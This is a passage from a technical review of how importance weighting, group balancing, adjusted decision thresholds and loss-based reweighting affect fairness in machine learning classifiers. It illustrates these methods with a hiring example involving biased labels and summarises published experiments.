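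The accuracy of the validation labels matters as much as their number. If the same recruiters labelled the company's validation set, Li and Liu's accuracy constraint would count accepting a wrongly rejected applicant as an error, and the equal opportunity gap would cover only the people the recruiters had approved.

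## The case that weights lose their effect in large networks

All the methods so far depend on a record's weight affecting the model. It does when the model cannot fit every label, as with the conflicting labels of group B's 30 suitable applicants, because the weights then influence which records the model gets wrong. But real records usually differ in some detail, and a large network can use those details to fit every label, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation. It leaves no errors to trade off, and several papers since 2018 have found that the weights can then lose their effect.

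### Two records and one boundary

Suppose a small model scores applicants on a test result and on experience, both in units above or below the average:

score = a × test + b × experience

The model accepts anyone with a score above zero. Its training data contain two applicants. The first is one unit above average on the test, average in experience, and correctly labeled "suitable". The second is average on the test, one unit above average in experience, and wrongly labeled "unsuitable". Any positive coefficient a on the test and negative coefficient b on experience fit both labels, so the data are separable.

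Cross-entropy for such a model is also known as the logistic loss. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing a and making b more negative. If both start at zero, the first record has weight 1 and the second has weight w, many tiny steps lead to

a + exp(a) = 1 + t

|b| + exp(|b|) = 1 + w × t

where t is the number of steps times the step size. When t is large, a is close to log t and |b| is close to log t + log w. A weight of 0.1 therefore lowers |b| by about 2.3, and a weight of 0.001 lowers it by about 6.9. These reductions stay fixed while a and |b| grow without limit, so the ratio a / |b| approaches 1.

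That ratio determines whom the model accepts. For an applicant with a test result of 1, it is the amount of experience above which the model says no:

| Training time t | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.001 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.1 | 93 | no limit |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 4.2 | no limit |
| 1 million | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | no limit |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | no limit |
| Endless training | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

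Every positive weight eventually leads to the same boundary, the line where test and experience are equal. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest record on either side. If the weight is exactly zero, b never changes and experience never counts against anyone.

Convergence to the common boundary can be extremely slow. For example, with a weight of 0.1 on the wrong label, the model accepts a new applicant with a test result of 1 and experience of 1.5 until t is about 1,000. With a weight of 0.001, it accepts the same applicant until t is about a billion.

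Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why the weights do not affect the boundary. Increasing a record's weight is like adding copies of it, and copies in the same place do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest records.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for linear models on separable data, with any fixed weights between 1/M and M for some number M. Their bound on the distance to the maximum-margin boundary shrinks in proportion to 1 / log t, which matches the slow pace in the table. The bound also includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the records' shares in determining that boundary and their shares of the total weight. In the example, this divergence is 0.55 for a weight of 0.1, 2.8 for 0.001 and infinite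 for zero. They also showed that the weights do not affect the final margin of certain neural networks that separate the data, provided any penalty on large parameters is very weak.

### How the effect faded in experiments

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this on realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs, but by the end that share had no clear relationship to the weights.

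The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same label for a test image, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but started from different random parameters. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the weights still had little effect because the network could fit the flipped labels too. But they weighted whole classes, whereas BADS tries to give wrong labels less weight than correct ones.

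The weights' effect often took longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase-recognition task, its share of positive predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and reached the same general conclusion.

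Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a similar problem with weights that change during training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest group loss. It keeps one weight per group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. If the network fits every training example, every group's loss is close to zero, and the method has almost nothing left to improve.

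They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds the cue is the background behind a bird, in CelebA it is gender when the task is to recognise blond hair, and in MultiNLI it is a negation word when the task is to spot contradictions. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, with groups defined by cue and label:

| Dataset | Near-perfect fit: ordinary | Near-perfect fit: group DRO | Strong penalty: ordinary | Strong penalty: group DRO | Early stopping: ordinary | Early stopping: group DRO |
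|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | – | – | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI when the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The team concluded that it brought no improvement in this setting, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds even though both networks fitted every training image. A perfect fit therefore does not always remove the effect of the weights within a normal training run.

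The strong penalty is an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The team made it 1,000 times the usual size on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. Neither network could then fit all the training data, and both made more errors on the smallest groups with ordinary training than with group DRO. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

### Larger networks and discarded examples

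In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size and trained networks of increasing width on CelebA. The narrowest network made errors on the training data but reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on the test data. Networks wide enough to fit every training image scored below 40% on the same measure, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy, while models that fit all the training data reached 57.6% at most.

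The proposed explanation is that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. A network that relies on gender to predict hair colour only has to memorise the exceptions, such as blond men. One that relies on the hair itself may have to memorise every photograph in which the hair colour is hard to see. If exceptions are rare and gender is easy to recognise, relying on gender takes less memorising. In simulations with groups of equal size, large models did better than small models on the worst group.

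Removing examples improved a large network's worst-group accuracy where weighting had failed to. The team cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network trained with weights on all the data averaged 88.7% but reached only 74.4% on the worst group. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing part of a class changed their network's predictions, and that weights did not undo the change.

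### Theorems for changing weights

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training. They considered any method, such as Group DRO, that repeatedly assigns weights to the examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors to the parameters, and the example weights change only the multiples. If no feature vector is a linear combination of the others, only one set of parameters that training can reach fits every label exactly. Any weights that bring the training loss to zero therefore lead to those parameters. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all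 ended with the same parameters.

The theorems require different things of the model and the weights:

| Model and loss | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Training loss goes to zero | Same parameters as ordinary training |
| Very wide network, squared loss | Every weight settles at a positive value | Almost the same predictions as ordinary training |
| Linear, logistic loss | Weights stay above some positive level, training loss goes to zero and the boundary settles | Maximum-margin boundary |
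| Linear, logistic loss | Every weight settles at a positive value | Same boundary, with no need to assume that the loss vanishes |

All four also require linearly independent examples or, for neural networks, linearly independent gradients of the predictions. Group B's 30 indistinguishable applicants violate this condition. For wide networks, the difference from ordinary training shrinks at least as fast as width^(−1/4), so making every layer 16 times wider halves the bound on this difference.

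There is no equivalent theorem for wide networks trained with logistic loss and no penalty, which is closer to common practice. The parameters then grow without limit, and the linear approximation behind the proof no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues show that if an L2 penalty is weak enough for the network to fit the training data closely, its predictions still match those of a maximum-margin model wherever that model is confident. A penalty has to make the training fit noticeably worse before the weights can have much lasting effect.

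### Ways to keep the weights working

The theorems describe the end of training, so one remedy is to stop earlier. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines what weights do before their effect fades. The experiment trained a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

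They explain the delay with a simplified model that has squared loss and freely adjustable features. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that reflects how many examples display it. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the delay between the first and last distinctions, as a multiple of the time needed for the first, is

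ordinary training: √R − 1

weighted training: √2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1

The second formula assumes weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. These weights reduce the delay from 2.16 to 0.13 when R = 10, and from 9 to 0.29 when R = 100. Training reaches the same solution with or without the weights. The analysis covers fitting the training data and assumes correct labels, so it does not show when to stop training if some labels are wrong.

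Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which weighting methods of this kind did not significantly improve on ordinary training in real applications, even with early stopping. Byrd and Lipton object that, with early stopping or an L2 penalty, the strength of the weighting depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and there is no clear rule for choosing either. In their experiments, dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect of the weights.

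Wang, Chatterji and colleagues change the loss instead. They attribute the fading to the logistic loss's exponential tail, which turns a weight into a fixed shift in the score. They replace it with a tail that falls as a power of the score, such as 1 / score, which makes the weight's effect permanent. In the two-record example, the ratio a / |b| then tends to (1/w)^(1/3), which is 2.2 for a weight of 0.1 and 10 for a weight of 0.001.

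In experiments on unbalanced CIFAR-10 and CelebA data, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues trained networks until they fitted every example. With weights, the new loss achieved test accuracy up to nine points higher than cross-entropy. But the new loss does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels. In the example, b is still negative, so the second applicant is still rejected. The small weight only limits how much the mistake affects other applicants.

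Another option is to keep the trainable part of the model small. In last-layer retraining, practitioners freeze a trained network and fit only its final layer again, often on new data. That layer usually cannot fit every label, so the weights still matter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class with squared loss and bell-shaped feature distributions. If p is the rare class's share and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

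(1 − p)/p + ((1 − p)/p − 1) × δ / (2p − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this ratio equals 4, but the best weight is 7. As δ approaches 2p (0.4 here), the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalise the error rates.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA by predicting straight hair, which appears in 21% of the images. They counted only the three dimensions that captured 99% of the variation in the features. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, compared with a class ratio of 3.8, and the larger weight gave much better results on the worse-off class. In their theory, weighting also works better than discarding common examples, especially when data are scarce. The advantage that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in discarding data therefore seems to depend on the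 model being large enough to fit all the training data.

### Sparse weights that never reach zero

None of these papers analyses BADS or Fair-BADS, so we can only infer what they imply for sparse weights. BADS is close to the methods that Zhai and colleagues study, because its noise is tiny and its reference set acts like extra training examples with a constant weight of 1. But their result requires that no weight tends to zero, which BADS does not guarantee.

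If an example's loss stays above the threshold by a constant amount, its sigmoid weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/t without ever reaching zero. Suppose the wrong label in the two-record example has a weight of 1/(1 + t). The experience limit is then 3.2 at t = 100, 5.5 at one million and 8.5 at one trillion. It keeps rising instead of returning to 1, so the record gradually loses its influence, as if someone had removed it. Both losses still tend to zero and the boundary still settles, so the logistic-loss theorem fails to apply only because the weight vanishes. With squared loss, the same weights would make no difference in the end.

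If the network memorises the wrong label early, however, the loss falls, the downward push on the weight weakens, and the weight can settle at a positive value. For a linear model, the theorem then applies, and long training leads to the same boundary as equal weights on the training and reference data combined. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the weight falls faster than the network memorises the label.

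The relative speed of the weight and model updates probably matters. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) examined methods that update the two together. When the model changed much more slowly than the weights, only a few examples kept a non-zero weight, and the model generalised poorly because it had so little data. BADS uses a different weight update, so this result may not apply to it. Xu, Ye and Ruan found that their learned weights converged to a constant during training. But they added 1 to the sigmoid, which kept every weight between 1 and 2, so the experiment is weak evidence about sparse weights.

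Fair-BADS is further from the setting the theorems cover. Its particles influence one another, and the pull towards the centre moves the weights independently of the training loss. It also used ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which normally include batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still affected a residual network with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs, but not the same network without it, and they could not explain the difference.

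In a short run, giving a data point a very small weight is almost the same as removing it. At t = 100 in the example, a weight of 0.001 puts the experience limit at 93. BADS produced similarly small average weights when it fine-tuned OpenLLaMA. If that run was as short as fine-tuning usually is, the weights' loss of effect would hardly have mattered.

In a long training run, the same small weight can lose most of its effect. The BADS test on noisy photographs fits this pattern, since accuracy began to drop late in training, after about 150 passes over the images. The sparsity level was 0.8, so many wrong labels probably kept substantial weights. The experiment did not compare small weights with zero weights, so the decline could have other causes.

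Rounding small weights to zero would make the selection permanent. A user could run BADS, delete every example with a weight below 0.01 and train a new model on the rest. The deleted labels could not affect the new model, however long it trained, although deleting an example changes a maximum-margin boundary only if the example helped to determine it. SWAPE's clipping does something similar during training.

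The cutoff would then matter a lot. A wrong label with a weight of 0.02 would stay in the data, and a large network could eventually fit it as closely as any other. The length of the first run also matters, because a weight in the earlier sigmoid example needed about 110 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and stopping after 50 steps would leave that record in the data. Rounding also makes mistakes permanent. If the model has already learned the recruiters' bias, the cutoff could delete group B's 10 correct labels and keep the 20 wrong ones.

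## The case for fixed group weights or adjusted thresholds

BADS fits a weight for every training example, which requires a sparsity prior and a reference set. Several large comparisons suggest that much simpler methods can do as well when the data include group labels. A practitioner can balance the data by applying a few fixed weights or discarding examples. They can also leave training unchanged and give each group its own decision threshold, the score above which the model's answer is yes.

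### Balancing by class or by group

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested simple balancing on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The CivilComments task is to spot toxic online comments, and the misleading cue is a mention of an identity, such as a religion or gender. Each group again combines a label with a cue.

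Two of the simple methods discard examples until every class, or every group, is as small as the smallest one. The other two keep all the data but draw rare examples more often, so each batch contains, on average, equal numbers from every class or group. Sampling this way has the same average effect as a fixed weight.

The specialised methods were group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a model briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first model's mistakes appear several times. It is a crude way of learning a weight for each example. Every method got 50 random combinations of training settings, with five runs of each. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

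| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Weighting by class | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Discarding by class | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Weighting by group | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
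| Discarding by group | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding by group averages 82.2% and group DRO averages 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Negation words appear in only 7% of its sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest also leaves about 4% of the data.

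Discarding images is just as severe on Waterbirds, leaving 224 of 4,795, yet it gave the best result there. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the extra data. With discarding, a pass over the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for weighting by group and 39 for group DRO.

These results depended on careful tuning. The team used validation data with group labels to choose the settings and stopping time for every method, including ordinary training. When the team chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, weighting by group lost 12 points and group DRO lost 10, as one would expect if weights lose their effect once a network fits all its training data. Discarding examples by group lost only 1.5 points.

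### Longer training and the position of the small group

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied training without early stopping. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments until the training loss was close to zero. They balanced only the classes, because group labels are often unavailable.

LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in CelebA and CivilComments either by multiplying the rare class's loss or by drawing its examples more often. With both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended up no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the small group within the rare class. In CelebA, that group consists of 1,387 blond men among 162,770 people, and class weights make each of them count almost six times as much as a person without blond hair.

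Discarding examples by class helped on CelebA but hurt results on Waterbirds. In CelebA, blond men belong to the rare class, so discarding people without blond hair keeps every blond man and raises the group's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, land birds shown over water belong to the common class, so discarding cuts their number from 184 to about 56.

A mixed method partly avoids both problems. It discards part of the common class, then draws equally from the two classes. This method had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone was best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to these same choices on all three datasets.

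The CelebA result is 11 points below the best result for discarding examples by group in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. The networks and training times also differed, so the lack of group labels may explain only part of the gap.

Larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with suitable class balancing. The improvement reached 12 points even among networks that fitted all the training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had found the opposite as networks grew wider, so size alone does not determine whether balancing works.

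### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose the company's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and shortlists everyone above 0.5. In the test on 100 new applicants, it found 27 of group A's 30 suitable applicants but only 15 of group B's 30. The company keeps the threshold at 0.5 for group A and tries lower ones for group B:

| Threshold for group B | Suitable and shortlisted | Unsuitable and shortlisted | Correct decisions |
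|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 34 of 50 |
| 0.4 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 39 of 50 |
| 0.3 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 42 of 50 |
| 0.2 | 29 of 30 (97%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 39 of 50 |

A threshold of 0.3 closes the equal opportunity gap without retraining, because the model now finds 90% of suitable applicants in each group. Correct decisions across both groups rise from 78 to 86.

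Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because it also requires equal false positive rates, which are now 15% in group A and 25% in group B. With these scores, the company can equalize them exactly only by making worse decisions in group A. It could ignore the scores of 13% of group A's applicants and accept 90% of those applicants at random. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 25%, with 84 correct decisions on average. If the company tolerates a 10-point difference in false positive rates, it can keep the two thresholds and the 86 correct decisions.

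### Cruz and Hardt's 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier studies often judged adjusted thresholds unfairly, both by requiring them to achieve exact equality while other methods only reduced the gap, and by comparing methods built on models of different quality.

To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate decisions for any permitted gap. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds for accuracy alone to show how good the underlying scores are. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted its thresholds to meet each permitted gap.

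They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, five from US census surveys and one from a survey of medical spending. The census tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. In each round, they compared 20 combinations of model and training method, with 50 random settings for each. One of the fairness methods was exponentiated gradient reduction, which retrains a model on a series of reweighted and partly relabelled datasets.

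In every case, the most accurate model, once its thresholds were adjusted, matched or beat all the others within the margin of error. Exponentiated gradient reduction also took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version of the same model. Fairness training was still useful on three of the five census tasks, where a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores.

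A theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its thresholds gives nearly the best decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think standard methods produce such scores on tabular data. They did not test images or text, where a model may rely on a misleading cue and have poor scores for one group. They also left out Kamiran and Calders's reweighing.

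### How reweighing compares with 16 other methods

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, including reweighing. They used eight tasks from five tabular datasets and seven types of model, with 50 runs for each combination.

Each method was judged against a deliberately crude baseline, which replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common label. This narrows the gap between groups but makes the model perform worse. A method has a good trade-off if it narrows the gap with less loss of performance than the baseline.

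Reweighing had the best overall record. It improved both fairness and predictive performance in 27% of cases and achieved a good trade-off between them in another 50%. It made both worse in 12% of cases, compared with 25% across all methods. It caused a significant drop in performance less often than any other method, in 27% of scenarios compared with an average of 53%. Chen and colleagues say this is because reweighing leaves features and labels unchanged.

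Reweighing was dependable but had the best trade-off in only 13% of scenarios, while Fairway led with 30%. Fairway removes individual training examples with ambiguous labels, then tunes the model for both accuracy and fairness. Its success gives some support to selecting examples individually, although the tuning may explain part of that success.

Chen and colleagues found that equalized odds post-processing had the best trade-off in only 4% of scenarios. They tested a quite different version of the method from Cruz and Hardt, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The version Chen and colleagues tested changes a model's yes-or-no answers at random instead of moving the threshold on its scores. In the hiring example, using it to raise group B's true positive rate to 90% means accepting a random 80% of the group's rejected applicants. That adds about 15 unsuitable people to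 the shortlist, whereas a threshold of 0.3 adds four.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data designed to protect privacy. Reweighing gave the most stable improvement of the three data-processing methods, though these methods lowered predictive performance somewhat while reducing disparities.

### Choosing which groups to balance

The strongest recent test of fixed group weights supports them only when the user picks the right groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photos and online comments. A diagnostic chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex inspired the study. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which were not equally common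 in men and women.

The team built a similar shortcut into each dataset. In the X-ray data, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. Its presence or absence matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in training, but was unrelated to it in the test data. The table shows accuracy by sex, or by the equivalent attribute in the other datasets. The figures average the four datasets and, where groups were balanced, group DRO and a method that draws equally from every group:

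| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Balancing by sex did not reduce the gap between the sexes, while balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis halved it. After balancing by sex, the shortcut still gives the right answer for 87.5% of the training data. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis lowers that to 50%, so the shortcut no longer helps the model. The gain in accuracy is better established than the reduction in the gap, because the gaps varied a lot between runs and ordinary training had a gap of less than one point on two of the datasets.

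Equal drawing and group DRO gave similar results, which supports using simple balancing. But a gap between groups A and B would not necessarily mean that the company should balance A and B. If its model relies on employee referrals, for example, and these are more common in group A, balancing by referral and label may work better.

Thresholds also have a mixed record in recent work. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested them in eight evaluations in areas including lending, criminal justice and health care. They reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the demographic parity gap started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap started below 0.05. Narla had fitted the thresholds to the training data, and each of the five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either fitted the thresholds to separate data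 or set a minimum group size. The study did not include reweighting, so it does not show whether thresholds or reweighting works better.

### Wrong labels and unknown group membership

Jiang and Nachum object that post-processing adjusts the model, even though the bias is often in the training data. How much this matters depends on which labels are wrong.

In the hiring file, where recruiters marked down 20 of group B's 30 suitable applicants, an ordinary model gives all 30 a score of one-third and the unsuitable applicants a score near zero. The scores are too low, but the order is right, so a threshold of 0.3 accepts exactly the right people. Fixed weights do the same thing in a different way. Giving a group's positive labels k times the weight of its negative ones multiplies the odds of a positive label by k, so a sufficiently flexible model accepts anyone whose original score is above

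1 / (1 + k)

Blum and Stangl's factor of 6 is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.14.

The company still has to choose the threshold, and biased labels can lead it to the wrong one. Equal opportunity works here because finding all 10 recorded positives in group B means accepting all 30 applicants. Equalized odds, the criterion in Cruz and Hardt's study, fails because the most accurate rule on the recorded labels also accepts 10 of group A's unsuitable applicants at random to match group B's recorded false positive rate of 50%.

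No group threshold can repair a bias that changes the order of the scores. Suppose the 20 applicants whom the recruiters marked down all went to an evening college, and the other 10 did not. The model would learn to score evening students as low as unsuitable applicants. A lower threshold would let in evening students and unsuitable applicants alike, and a larger weight on positive labels would not help because the evening students have no positive labels. Learning one weight per person could be worth the extra work here, because it could reduce the influence of the 20 wrong labels and let the reference set guide the model instead.

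Adjusted thresholds also require the company to know each applicant's group when it decides. Applicants might not disclose it, and the law might forbid using it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, a rule that could cover a shortlisting model. Fixed group weights need this information only during training, and BADS does not need it at all.

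Smaller studies add biased labels to the training data and test against correct ones, which the comparisons by Idrissi, LaBonte, Cruz and Hardt, Chen, Alloula, and Narla do not do. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) added label bias and under-representation, and found that the performance of many fairness methods varied widely. Exponentiated gradient reduction and Jiang and Nachum's weighting stayed stable when the bias was under-representation.

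*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) compared adjusting decisions after training with applying a constraint during training, as ways to impose equalized odds on models trained with biased labels. The two methods worked about equally well when the groups had the same share of positives, but the constraint came closer to the best possible classifier when the shares differed.

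None of this evidence directly shows whether BADS or Fair-BADS improves on the simpler methods. Idrissi, Chen, Cruz and Hardt, and LaBonte published their comparisons before BADS appeared, and Alloula and Narla tested neither BADS nor Fair-BADS.

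## Whether a high loss marks a wrong label or a neglected group

Fixed group weights and adjusted thresholds require group labels. Without them, most weighting methods rely on the loss. BADS lowers the weight of examples whose loss exceeds a shared threshold, because a model often has trouble fitting a wrong label. Other researchers raise the weight of high-loss examples because they see a high loss as a sign that training has neglected a group of people.

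Both explanations can hold within one file. Suppose the company has six applicants, all recorded as suitable. The losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 in group A, and 0.5 and 2.0 in group B. The high loss in group A is Dan's. He is a weak applicant whom a recruiter marked as suitable by mistake. The high loss in group B is Eva's. She is well qualified but trained through an apprenticeship that is rare in the file. The model gives each a 13.5% chance of being suitable, which is reasonable for Dan and badly wrong for Eva. Because their losses are equal, any rule based on the loss alone has to treat them the same.

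Trimmed-loss selection keeps only a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest losses. If it keeps four of the six, it drops Dan and Eva. BADS does nearly the same. With a target total weight of 4 and σ² = 0.1, its best weights for Dan and Eva are both 0, and those for the other four sum to 3.95.

### The case for raising the weight

Ordinary training can neglect a small group because the group barely affects the average loss. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) argue that this neglect can reinforce itself. People stop using a speech recogniser or keyboard that works badly for them, so the next model has even less data about them. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training began fair, but chance fluctuations led it to favour one group. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell rapidly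 after about 300 rounds of retraining.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. If the distance is large enough, one of the allowed reweightings puts all the weight on the neglected group. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as that group's loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also limits the group's loss, even if nobody knows who belongs to the group.

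In practice the method minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a cutoff. Examples with losses below η have no effect. Above it, the square multiplies an example's gradient by 2 × (loss − η), which acts as its weight. With η = 0.4, Dan and Eva each get 3.2, the applicant with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.2, and the other three get nothing.

Hashimoto and colleagues set the allowed chi-square divergence to (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share. For a 20% group this is 16, although 1/α − 1, or 4, would already include every group of that size. The larger limit lets the worst case concentrate on a few extreme losses, which makes wrong labels more dangerous.

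In the simulation, the robust method kept accuracy at about 80%. The team also tested it on an autocomplete keyboard, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets and rate the experience, then used the answers to simulate which users would stay. The method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

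Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, wanted to avoid chasing isolated outliers. They train a second network, the adversary, which takes a record's features and label and returns a number f between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid. The record's weight is

wᵢ = 1 + N × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + f_N)

The adversary adjusts f to increase the weighted loss, while the main model is trained to reduce it. The adversary resembles the weight network in BADS, but it pushes weights in the opposite direction and keeps every weight at 1 or above.

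The adversary is deliberately simple, a linear model in the experiments, so it can rarely raise the weight of one record without also raising the weights of similar records. Suppose it can only distinguish group A's typical features from group B's. The average loss is 0.65 in group A and 1.25 in group B, so the adversary gives B more weight. If f is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, Dan's weight is 1.3 and Eva's is 3.5. The method can therefore give different weights to two people with the same loss, provided that the features distinguish the neglected group.

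Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. On Adult, the AUC for the smallest protected group rose from 0.875 to 0.942, compared with 0.933 for the best-tuned version of Hashimoto and colleagues' method. On law school data, it rose only from 0.824 to 0.832. On COMPAS, it rose from 0.774 to 0.785, but the lowest AUC of any group fell from 0.674 to 0.658.

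The team attributes the weak COMPAS results partly to noisy labels and partly to features that are poor predictors of race. A linear model predicted race from the features and label with 90% accuracy on Adult but only 61% on COMPAS. The Adult figure is less impressive than it looks, because most people in that dataset are White, so always guessing White would also be right most of the time.

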